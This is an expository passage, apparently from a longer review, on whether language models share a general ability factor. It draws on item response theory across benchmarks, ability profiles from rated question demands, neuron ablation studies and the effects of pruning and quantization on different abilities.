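Item response theory is a standard way to analyze answers one at a time. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, δ, and a discrimination, α, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−α(θ − δ))). This is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73 percent for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 88 percent for an item with a discrimination of 2. Researchers estimate these quantities from many test-takers' answers. As Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* explains, the items that fewer models answer correctly tend to be more difficult, and the items with the steepest differences between strong and weak models tend to be more discriminating. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.)

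In versions with several dimensions, each model has several abilities, each item has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities replaces θ. Strength in one ability can then make up for weakness in another. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used a version with one general ability that affects every item and further abilities that affect items to different degrees. They fitted it to 65 models' answers to 109,564 items. From a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen items, they could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. Their predictions were more accurate with several dimensions than with one.

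Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the answers of their 4,000 leaderboard models. They measured how well each structure predicted held-out answers by its AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. A single general factor reached 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95.

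Six unconnected benchmark factors with no general factor also reached 0.95, although they fitted the correlations between items less well. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a general factor, probably because each benchmark's own factor can capture what the benchmarks share. Under every structure, some items remained correlated after the researchers accounted for the factors, which suggests that these items overlap in ways unrelated to the abilities of interest.

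### Two dimensions in BenchMIRT

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies item response theory with several dimensions to 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks are meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The method recovered one dimension for general reasoning and one for safety without using these labels, and both appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

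| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning dimension | Correlation with safety dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
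| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The negative correlations for HarmBench and XSTest probably mean only that lower values on the safety dimension indicate safer behavior, since the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary.

Benchmark averages would have hidden some of what Ai2 found. In WildJailbreak, the 2,000 harmful prompts grouped with safety, while the 250 harmless ones, which test whether a model refuses too often, grouped with general reasoning. BBQ is usually considered a safety benchmark, but one of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi, also requires keeping track of who did what. Such items could affect the results of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which estimates one ability per benchmark for each of 134 models and then looks for factors among those abilities. The paper acknowledges that an item that depends on two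 abilities could distort the factors.

The separate safety dimension shows that the general factor doesn't extend to everything benchmarks measure. But it is weak evidence against a unified ability, because refusing to write a phishing email depends on what developers have trained a model to do as well as on what it can do. All six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the reasoning dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97, but with ten safety benchmarks in the set, a split between safety and reasoning could easily hide finer divisions within reasoning. Ai2 warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions and notes that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

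BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of held-out answers, compared with 70 percent for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Much of that gain could come from accounting for how hard each question is, so the comparison doesn't show that using two abilities predicts answers better than using one.

### A factor in models' confidence

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks. For SQuAD, whose questions normally come with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, they removed the passages and asked whether the models could answer without them. A single factor accounted for about 55 percent of the variance in confidence on SQuAD and 68 percent of the variance in correct answers.

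Some models answer yes much more readily than others, which distorts ordinary correlations. Suppose two models rank 1,000 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 900 and the other only to the easiest 100. Their answers correlate at just 0.11. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlations, which treat a model as answering yes when a hidden level of confidence exceeds its threshold, and estimate how closely the hidden levels are related.

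Most studies of the general factor correlate tests across models, but Moran and Whiting correlated models across questions. A large factor in their analysis means that the models agree on which questions are hard, so it isn't a general ability. Their result for correct answers doesn't support a general factor in language models, although they present it as further evidence of one. Twenty models with identical abilities would tend to fail the same hard questions and would therefore correlate strongly across questions, but they would have no general factor.

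The pattern was also less clear outside SQuAD. Three or four factors mattered on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. The mathematics and coding data did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

The models' shared estimate of difficulty was only partly accurate. On SQuAD, the questions' positions on the confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with their positions on the correctness factor. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting excluded questions on which nearly all the models agreed. When two models were about equally accurate, the difference in their confidence on a question did almost nothing to predict which one would get it right. Models trained to reason often solved mathematics problems before saying whether they could, which is the only reason mathematics seemed to be an exception.

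Moran and Whiting also asked Claude 3 Haiku about each SQuAD question 20 times. How often it said yes predicted which questions it answered correctly with an AUC of 0.62, but the average confidence of all the models was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.75. Asking a model about its strengths is therefore a poor way to identify them.

### More questions do not mean more models

All these analyses still compare models with one another, and splitting benchmarks into items adds questions without adding models. Ai2's analysis has 34,000 questions but still only 100 models. Having few models can seriously limit what researchers can test. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), 29 models answered 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam. With so few models, the correlations between items could not support confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure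 specified in advance.

The abilities that item response theory estimates are also relative to the models in the data, like other factor scores.

### Reading abilities from one model's answers

A different approach is to rate what each question demands and see where a single model starts to fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of rated questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The paper is a preprint of a study that *Nature* published in April 2026.

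They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 to "5 and above". Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. They separately rated how hard the answer is to guess. In one well-known puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

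GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. Its average agreement with the consensus of five people was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by the level of science knowledge they require and leave out any with a higher level on another scale. They plot the share that the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. They define the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3.

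Llama's ability score of 4.3 doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so adding 1,000 stronger models to the study wouldn't change it. Item response theory rates a question as difficult when other models get it wrong, whereas here a rubric sets the question's level and the curve uses only Llama's answers. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues contrast this method with the factor analyses by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac, which need a population of models.

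The ability is also less sensitive than an average score to the mix of questions. Llama answered 62 percent of the roughly 3,800 selected science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 questions at level 5 another 500 times would lower this average to below 40 percent but wouldn't change the success rate at any level, so the ability would stay the same.

The profile depends on the rubrics, the rater and how the researchers fit the curve. They add an artificial point at level 20 with zero success and half of the total weight in the fit. The best models still answer many level-5 questions correctly, so their estimated abilities above 5 probably depend heavily on that point.

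Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Larger models generally had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative demands, even when they were fairly small. The models therefore differ in their relative strengths as well as their overall ability, which is hard to explain with a single quantity. But this evidence too comes from comparing models, so it doesn't directly show how any one of them works inside.

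The predictions are evidence about individual models because the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each one, using the question ratings and that model's own results. The average AUC, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. A single model's successes and failures thus follow a pattern that partly carries over to unfamiliar tests.

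### Why a profile is not a mechanism

Zhou and colleagues say their method gives causal explanations. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. This explanation identifies the demand the model couldn't meet, but not what inside the network caused the failure.

A hearing test has the same limitation. It measures the quietest sound a person can hear at each pitch, so one person's results are enough to predict which sounds they will miss. But an ordinary test through headphones can't show whether the problem is in the middle ear or the inner ear. To find out, an audiologist bypasses the middle ear by sending vibrations through the skull.

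Similarly, a model with an ability of 4 in both logic and law might use one process for both or a separate process for each. Two networks that gave identical answers would have identical profiles, even if they worked differently inside.

Even the separation between abilities is imperfect, because a question that requires level-4 science can also require level-4 logic. Suppose half of the level-4 science questions do, and a model knows all the science but fails whenever a question requires level-4 logic. It will get half of those science questions right, so its science ability will be measured at about 4, although its only weakness is in logic. Overlapping demands can therefore make separate abilities look more alike than they are.

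Profiles could still be useful for comparing a model with an altered copy of itself, because the scales don't depend on any other models.

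## Which abilities fail together when parts of a model are disabled

In ablation, researchers disable parts of a network and test the model again to find out which parts are responsible for its successes and failures. Similarly, neuropsychologists study people with brain lesions (areas of damage from a stroke or injury) and record which abilities each person has lost.

### What a pattern of losses can show

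Neuropsychologists call it an association when brain damage impairs two abilities together, and a dissociation when it impairs one but spares the other. The dissociation is double if different damage impairs the second ability but spares the first.

Two abilities failing together is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because the damage may have hit two separate mechanisms at once. In the human frontal lobe, for example, language areas lie right beside areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task, so one stroke can easily affect both.

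A single dissociation is also weak evidence that two abilities are separate. Suppose mathematics and factual recall depend on the same resource, and an undamaged model has 100 units of it. Mathematics suffers when fewer than 90 units remain, but recall suffers only below 50. Damage that leaves 60 units will then impair mathematics and spare recall.

A double dissociation can rule out the explanation that the damaged copies differ only in how much of a single resource they have left. If having less of the resource never improves a score, the copy with less of it can't beat the other on any test. So if one copy is worse than the other at mathematics but better at recall, a single resource can't explain both results.

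Scores on the same test must be compared between copies. Suppose copy A loses 30 points in mathematics and 10 in recall, while copy B loses 4 in mathematics and 6 in recall. Copy A's larger loss is in mathematics and copy B's is in recall, but copy A lost more than copy B on both tests, so it may simply have less of a resource that both abilities use.

The explanations of the general factor imply different effects of damage. If one quantity inside a model causes all its scores, no damage should produce a double dissociation. If a model has a general mechanism as well as specific skills, some damage should lower every score and other damage only a few. If scale improves many unconnected mechanisms, most damage should lower only a few scores. The view that the factor describes only differences between models is compatible with all of these results, because it implies nothing about what is inside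 a model.

### Brain damage and the structure of intelligence

Very different theories of human intelligence can explain why scores on mental tests correlate. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) argue that fit statistics are not enough to choose between these theories. They use brain lesions as a further test, because the theories predict different effects when one part of the system fails.

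Protzko and Colom conclude that damage to a small area of the cortex causes local deficits rather than a general decline. This is a problem for theories such as mutualism, in which abilities support one another and a loss in one should therefore spread to others. They also reject network theories and most theories in which each test draws on a sample of many small processes.

Two of the structures they consider compatible with the lesion evidence include a general factor. In a hierarchical structure, the general factor affects test scores through narrower abilities, while in a bifactor structure, it and the narrower abilities both affect scores directly. In either structure, a lesion can reduce one narrow ability without changing the general factor.

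A supporter of mutualism could reply that abilities help one another mainly while they are developing, so a lesion that impairs one ability in an adult need not impair the others. Local deficits would also be expected if the abilities were separate and an outside cause, such as schooling, made them correlate. The lesion evidence is therefore compatible with a general mechanism but does not show that one exists.

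Finding a part of the brain where damage lowers *g* itself would be better evidence. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) looked for one in 241 patients with localized brain damage. They calculated *g* from each patient's test scores and mapped where damage was associated with low *g*. These locations formed a fairly small network in the frontal and parietal lobes.

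Damage to a general mechanism could produce this result, but so could damage to several specific abilities at once, because *g* summarizes many scores. The study also compared different patients, and researchers rarely know how well a patient would have scored before the injury.

### How to damage a language model

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing how it responds to sentences and to meaningless strings. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded how strongly each unit responded. A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer of the network passes to the next. One of the Llama models has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total.

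They then ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to made-up words. They disabled the top-ranked units, up to 1 percent of the total (about 1,311 in that Llama model), and tested the model again. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units, using three different random selections, to check whether the harm came from losing those particular units or from losing any units at all.

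The simplest way to disable a unit is to set it to zero, but this can disrupt the model more than necessary. If a unit normally varies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes the information it carries but also gives later layers a value they never received in training. Setting the unit to its average, 10, removes the same information with less disruption.

The language units mattered a great deal in all ten models. Disabling language units equal to 0.125 percent of a model's units lowered its scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, while disabling random units lowered them by only 0.1. With 1 percent disabled, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units disabled it still produced the usual ending.

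But this kind of damage reveals little about how a model's other abilities are organized. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model that can't understand its input can't do any task presented in words. Mathematics, law and recall would all fail together, even if the damage didn't touch anything specific to them.

The size of the losses can also be misleading when a model collapses completely. Suppose a model scores 85 percent on one test and 65 percent on another, both with four answer options, and damage reduces it to guessing. It will then score about 25 percent on each, a loss of 60 points on one test and 40 on the other. The 3 to 2 ratio between these losses depends only on the original scores and the number of options. Milder damage is more informative because the model can still read the questions and give sensible answers.

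### The search for reasoning units

In people, a set of brain areas called the multiple-demand network becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder, and researchers have linked it to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An equivalent in language models would be a good candidate for a general mechanism. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for one by comparing each unit's response to hard and easy arithmetic. They disabled the top 1 percent of units on this comparison and gave the models 4,914 multiple-choice questions from MATH, at five levels of difficulty.

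If these units supported demanding thought, disabling them should have hurt performance most on the hardest questions. Only three of the ten models clearly showed this pattern. The researchers also looked for units specialized in social reasoning by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. They found evidence of such units in four of ten models.

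A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), used the same two comparisons on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the most responsive units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling random ones. On MATH, disabling the least responsive units lowered scores the most.

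Jamaa and colleagues also found that disabling the units chosen for arithmetic hurt performance on three tests of social reasoning more than disabling the units chosen for social reasoning did. But disabling the arithmetic units didn't hurt mathematics more than disabling random units. This counts against explaining the first result by a general mechanism, because units that support all difficult thinking should matter in every subject.

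More likely, the method picked the wrong units, since a unit can respond to a task without being needed for it. The comparisons were also narrow, testing arithmetic with only addition and subtraction and social reasoning with only ten stories of each kind. These failures are therefore weak evidence that models have no general mechanism.

### Losing arithmetic and keeping logic

Researchers can also choose what to remove from a model by how widely the model uses it, rather than by subject. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this with directions in a model's weights. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights, and its curvature is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights shift that way.

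Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the error by 1 unit on each of 1,000 texts. A nudge in another direction raises it by 100 units on one memorized text and has no effect on the other 999. The average rise is 1 unit for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. Directions with low average curvature are therefore the ones that affect the error on few texts.

Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers in OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the directions that accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature.

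| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics seems to have affected calculation in particular. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent. On factual questions, the model lost the most accuracy on kinds of facts that are rare in training text. Its accuracy on the names of companies' CEOs fell by 78 percent, but it could still name the largest cities of most countries about as well as before.

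The edited model lost about a third of its mathematics score but almost none of its logic score. On leaderboards, models that are much worse at mathematics are usually worse at logic too, so the edited model doesn't resemble a naturally weaker one. This counts against the locally homogeneous case, in which altering one model reproduces the pattern found across models.

However, this is only a single dissociation, because no edit in the study impaired logic while sparing arithmetic. Arithmetic may be easier to break, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Merullo and colleagues also can't tell whether the directions they removed held memorized sums or a precise procedure for calculating.

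The scores above 100 percent are weak evidence that the edit improved the model's logic. In Merullo and colleagues' example of an improvement, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, then makes a second mistake about the order of operations that happens to produce the right answer.

### Four groups of abilities in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language (8), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). In people, each of these four domains relies on a different brain network.

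Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave every neuron (a unit inside a layer's feed-forward part) a score for its importance to the task:

importance = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × (effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer)

To score highly, a neuron must therefore respond to the difference between the problems and influence the answer. One that responds without affecting the answer scores zero, which avoids the speedometer problem.

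For each task, Han and colleagues took the most important 0.1 percent of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. While the model worked on each of the other tasks, they replaced those neurons' values with values from the alternative version of the problem. They then compared the harm to tasks in the same domain with the harm to tasks in other domains. This is a stricter control than disrupting random units, because every set of neurons was important for some task.

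| Neurons disabled | Points lost on other tasks in the same domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues report that disabling parts of a model caused an average loss of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. The within-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which provides 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Some formal reasoning tasks are near-duplicates, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the within-domain average to 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain loss (7.9) and the cross-domain loss (2.0) was not statistically significant.

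Even so, language and physical reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Language tasks lost 20.4 points when the researchers disabled language neurons and only 0.4 when they disabled other domains' neurons. Physical tasks lost 16.0 points without physical neurons and 4.2 without other domains' neurons. A single shared resource can't explain why each kind of task lost more when its own neurons were disabled, and rescaling the scores wouldn't change that.

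The researchers also asked a Qwen model with some neurons disabled what happens to a rubber band left in a hot car. Without language neurons, it got the physics right but used poor grammar, while without physical neurons it wrote fluently but got the physics wrong.

Disabling language neurons did little harm in other domains in Han and colleagues' study, but it left the models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study barely able to write. Han and colleagues disabled a much smaller share of the network, and most of their language tasks tested grammar, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". A model can probably lose some of that skill and still understand a question.

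The pattern appeared in all six models, and it doesn't seem to come from shared vocabulary alone. In GPT-2, an early model that fails almost all the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

The size of the losses depends on how the researchers disabled the neurons. Replacing the neurons' values with those from the alternative problem pushes the model toward a wrong answer. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to their averages reduced it by only 8.0. The specialization remained with averaging, since the drop in other domains was just 0.6 points.

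The bigger limitation for the general factor is that this method would miss some general mechanisms. Suppose a group of neurons tracks intermediate steps in every kind of reasoning and has the same values for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. The difference is zero, so each neuron's importance is zero and the researchers would never select it. They are likely to find neurons that carry the content of a particular problem but miss those that support all problems in the same way.

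The data contain some signs that different abilities share parts of the model. When Han and colleagues disabled the top 5 percent of neurons in the Qwen model instead of the top 0.05 percent, the loss within a domain rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points. The loss in other domains rose proportionally more, from 1.2 to 16.6 points. They suggest that the larger selection includes less specialized neurons that many tasks use. Those neurons could belong to a general reasoning mechanism, or the model could need them to produce any answer.

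Even the smaller sets, each containing the top 0.1 percent of neurons, overlapped. For two tasks from different domains, an average of 3.0 percent of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with 12.9 percent for two tasks from the same domain. For random sets of the same size, the figure would be about 0.05 percent.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

Ruling out a single resource doesn't prove that a network has a separate module for each ability. Plaut (1995) demonstrated this in *Double dissociation without modularity*, using a small network that read words. Some damage impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and other damage did the reverse.

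*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happened. The network had feed-forward connections, which carried information from a word's spelling toward its meaning, and recurrent connections, which fed information back. Because concrete words had more features of meaning, the network made better use of the recurrent connections when processing them and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore reduced performance more on abstract words, while damaging the recurrent connections reduced it more on concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so neither set was a module for abstract or concrete words.

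The domains that Han and colleagues studied could differ in a similar way. Perhaps arithmetic depends more on parts that hold exact values, and social reasoning more on parts that combine loose clues, though every task uses both to some extent. This explanation works less well for the language neurons, because damage to a heavily shared part should have lowered scores in other domains by more than half a point.

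Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose damage lowers two abilities by 20 points on average, and each loss varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Among 1,000 damaged copies, about 23 will lose at least 14 points more on the first ability than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. A researcher who reported one copy from each group would seem to have found two separate mechanisms.

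This is a serious problem for studies of one or two unusual patients, but much less so for Han and colleagues, who averaged over 2,070 pairs of tasks and found the same pattern in every model.

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations are not generally a reliable way to uncover a mind's structure, and that each case also needs other evidence. For language models, that evidence could come from tracing what the disabled neurons compute.

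### Comparing the losses with the loadings

None of these ablation studies calculates factor loadings, so none tests whether the losses are proportional to them. But the results from Han and colleagues clearly fail VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test that doesn't use loadings, because different kinds of damage lowered the scores in very different proportions. Disabling language neurons lowered scores on language tasks about 44 times as much as scores on other tasks, while disabling other domains' neurons lowered language scores by almost nothing.

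This is strong evidence against a single cause, but it doesn't fairly test whether a general mechanism exists alongside specific skills. The researchers chose each set of neurons for its importance to one task, so they should have expected to find specific skills.

Factor analysis would be misleading for the same reason if the test-takers were copies of a model with targeted damage. Suppose a researcher makes four damaged copies, one for each domain, and each copy loses 20 points in its own domain and 1 point in each of the others. Across the four copies, the scores in any two domains correlate at −0.33. The correlation is negative because the researcher damaged a different domain in each copy, and it would be negative even if the model also had a general mechanism that none of the damage touched.

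A fairer test would disable random groups of neurons, or neurons that matter on average across all the tasks, but few enough that the model still gives sensible answers. Researchers could also compress the network, which damages it without targeting a particular subject. They would then compare the drops in test scores with loadings from a large set of other models that had taken the same tests.

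Detecting the differences in losses that the loadings imply would take a lot of questions, because the loadings on most benchmarks are so similar. Suppose the loadings imply losses of 12 points on one test and 10 on another. If each test has 1,000 questions and the damage changes a fifth of the answers, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The expected difference of 2 points is only about one standard error, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

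A test with a very low loading on the general factor would help more than extra questions. The picture version of Raven's matrices may be such a test, because its scores were almost unrelated to the benchmark average in Haznitrama and colleagues' small sample. If the general factor reflects a mechanism inside the model, damaging that mechanism should lower scores on most benchmarks but have little effect on the picture puzzles, whereas damage to infrastructure would probably lower both.

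## What pruning and quantization do to different abilities

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, by pruning (deleting parts of the network) or by quantization (storing its numbers at lower precision). Unlike the targeted ablations, compression isn't aimed at any one subject, and developers can apply it in small steps.

### How compression damages a network

The simplest kind of pruning takes the weights closest to zero and sets them to zero. A method called Wanda also takes into account the usual size of each weight's inputs, because a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large number. SparseGPT removes weights and then adjusts the others to keep each layer's output close to the original. Researchers can also delete larger parts, such as units, attention heads (components that move information between words) or whole layers.

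Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* values, and the gap between neighboring values is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^*b* − 1)

If the weights run from −0.30 to 0.30, the step is 0.04 at 4 bits and about 0.086 at 3 bits. A weight of 0.09 then becomes 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.13 at 3 bits. One very large weight would widen the range and make the rounding coarser for the others, so developers often calculate a separate step for each group of, say, 128 weights.

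How much pruning damages each ability can depend on the sample text used to choose which weights to remove. Wanda and SparseGPT make this choice by running sample text, normally from the web, through the network. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in this way, and the pruned model solved 36.9 percent of GSM8K's arithmetic problems. When they used mathematics and science problems as the sample text, the pruned model solved 55 percent.

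### Early results on facts and deep layers

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that pruning damages factual recall before it damages the ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value. They could remove 30 to 40 percent when the models answered questions from memory, 50 to 60 percent when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and 70 percent when the passage contradicted the real fact and the models had to answer from the passage.

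Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same pattern. They were much worse than larger models at recalling facts but almost as good at using the prompt. This is some evidence for the locally homogeneous case, in which a damaged model resembles a naturally weaker one. The resemblance is loose, though, because it concerns which ability declines more, not the exact scores.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole layers in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. Each layer adds something to the numbers it receives and passes on the sum. If it adds very little, removing it barely changes what the next layer receives. The researchers therefore looked for the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, deleted it, and briefly retrained the model to correct the mismatch between the layers on either side.

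When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 models, MMLU scores barely changed until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were gone, and then dropped to the level of guessing. In Qwen models, the drop came at about 20 percent. GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as any layers were removed. The researchers concluded that the shallow layers probably store knowledge and the deeper ones matter for work such as mathematical reasoning.

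Later work supports the difference between the tests but not the explanation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that models that lost layers recovered more easily on classification tasks than on tasks that required written reasoning, and that problems with arithmetic and matching parentheses persisted after retraining. But when von Rad and colleagues pruned weights in only the first or only the second half of the layers, reasoning fell in both cases, to 10 and 11 percent of its original level. These figures are hard to reconcile with their main results, because this pruning removed less than 10 percent of all the weights, while removing 50 percent with SparseGPT left 47.5 percent of the reasoning score.

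### Newer comparisons across abilities

Von Rad and colleagues compared several kinds of compression on the same model. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Global-MMLU here is a short version of MMLU in 14 languages. "2 of every 4" means that the method had to remove two weights from each group of four, which is more restrictive than removing any half of the weights.

| Copy of the model | MMLU | Global-MMLU | GSM8K |
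|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 61.4 | 49.3 | 71.6 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | 58.8 | 51.5 | 73.1 |
| Half of weights removed (SparseGPT) | 48.3 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Half of weights removed (Wanda) | 40.6 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| 2 of every 4 removed (SparseGPT) | 28.3 | 35.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 of every 4 removed (Wanda) | 27.6 | 31.5 | 4.4 |

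They conclude that compression largely preserves knowledge but harms reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages. That seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, who found that models lost facts first.

Question format probably explains much of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues made the models produce each fact, whereas MMLU offers four options. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) directly compares the two formats, using only questions that a model could answer in both before pruning. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but could still pick it from a list. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much knowledge a model can still produce unaided after pruning. Merullo and colleagues' weight edit also fits the earlier result, because it hurt performance less on questions with a source text than on questions answered from memory.

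Guessing also exaggerates the gap between knowledge and mathematics in this model. The SparseGPT copy kept 79 percent of its MMLU score and 48 percent of its GSM8K score, but guessing alone earns 25 points on MMLU. Counting only the points above 25, it kept 64 percent on MMLU, which leaves a gap about half as large as the one in the raw scores.

The claim about languages needs a similar correction, because half of the multilingual score that von Rad and colleagues report comes from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, on which the SparseGPT copy fell from 79 to 51 percent. On Global-MMLU, the same copy kept 83 percent of its original score, slightly more than on the English test. GPTQ quantization is a better example of a loss in other languages, since it did not lower the MMLU score but lowered the Global-MMLU score by 12 percent. Compressed models may also get worse at handling long documents.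 *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mekala and colleagues that found losses in long-context use, which would limit Jin and colleagues' finding that models remain good at using their prompts.

The damage from quantization depends mostly on the number of bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. With 4-bit weights, the best method lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 0.8 points in a 32-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. With 3-bit weights, the losses were 3.2 and 10.7 points. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, also found a sharp drop at 3 bits, where a cruder rounding method ruined 12 of 14 models.

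Cheng and colleagues also found that the order in which abilities fail differs between models. They measured how much compression raised a model's error in predicting the tokens of correct answers. Removing 30 percent of the weights affected question answering the most of three abilities in Gemma 4 31B, but the least in the Qwen3 models.

### When the harder task fails first

Harder tasks can fail first even if all tasks depend on the same resource. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 99 percent of the time, and compression lowers this to 97 percent for every step. Its success rate falls from 95 to 86 percent on five-step problems, but from 61 to 22 percent on 50-step problems.

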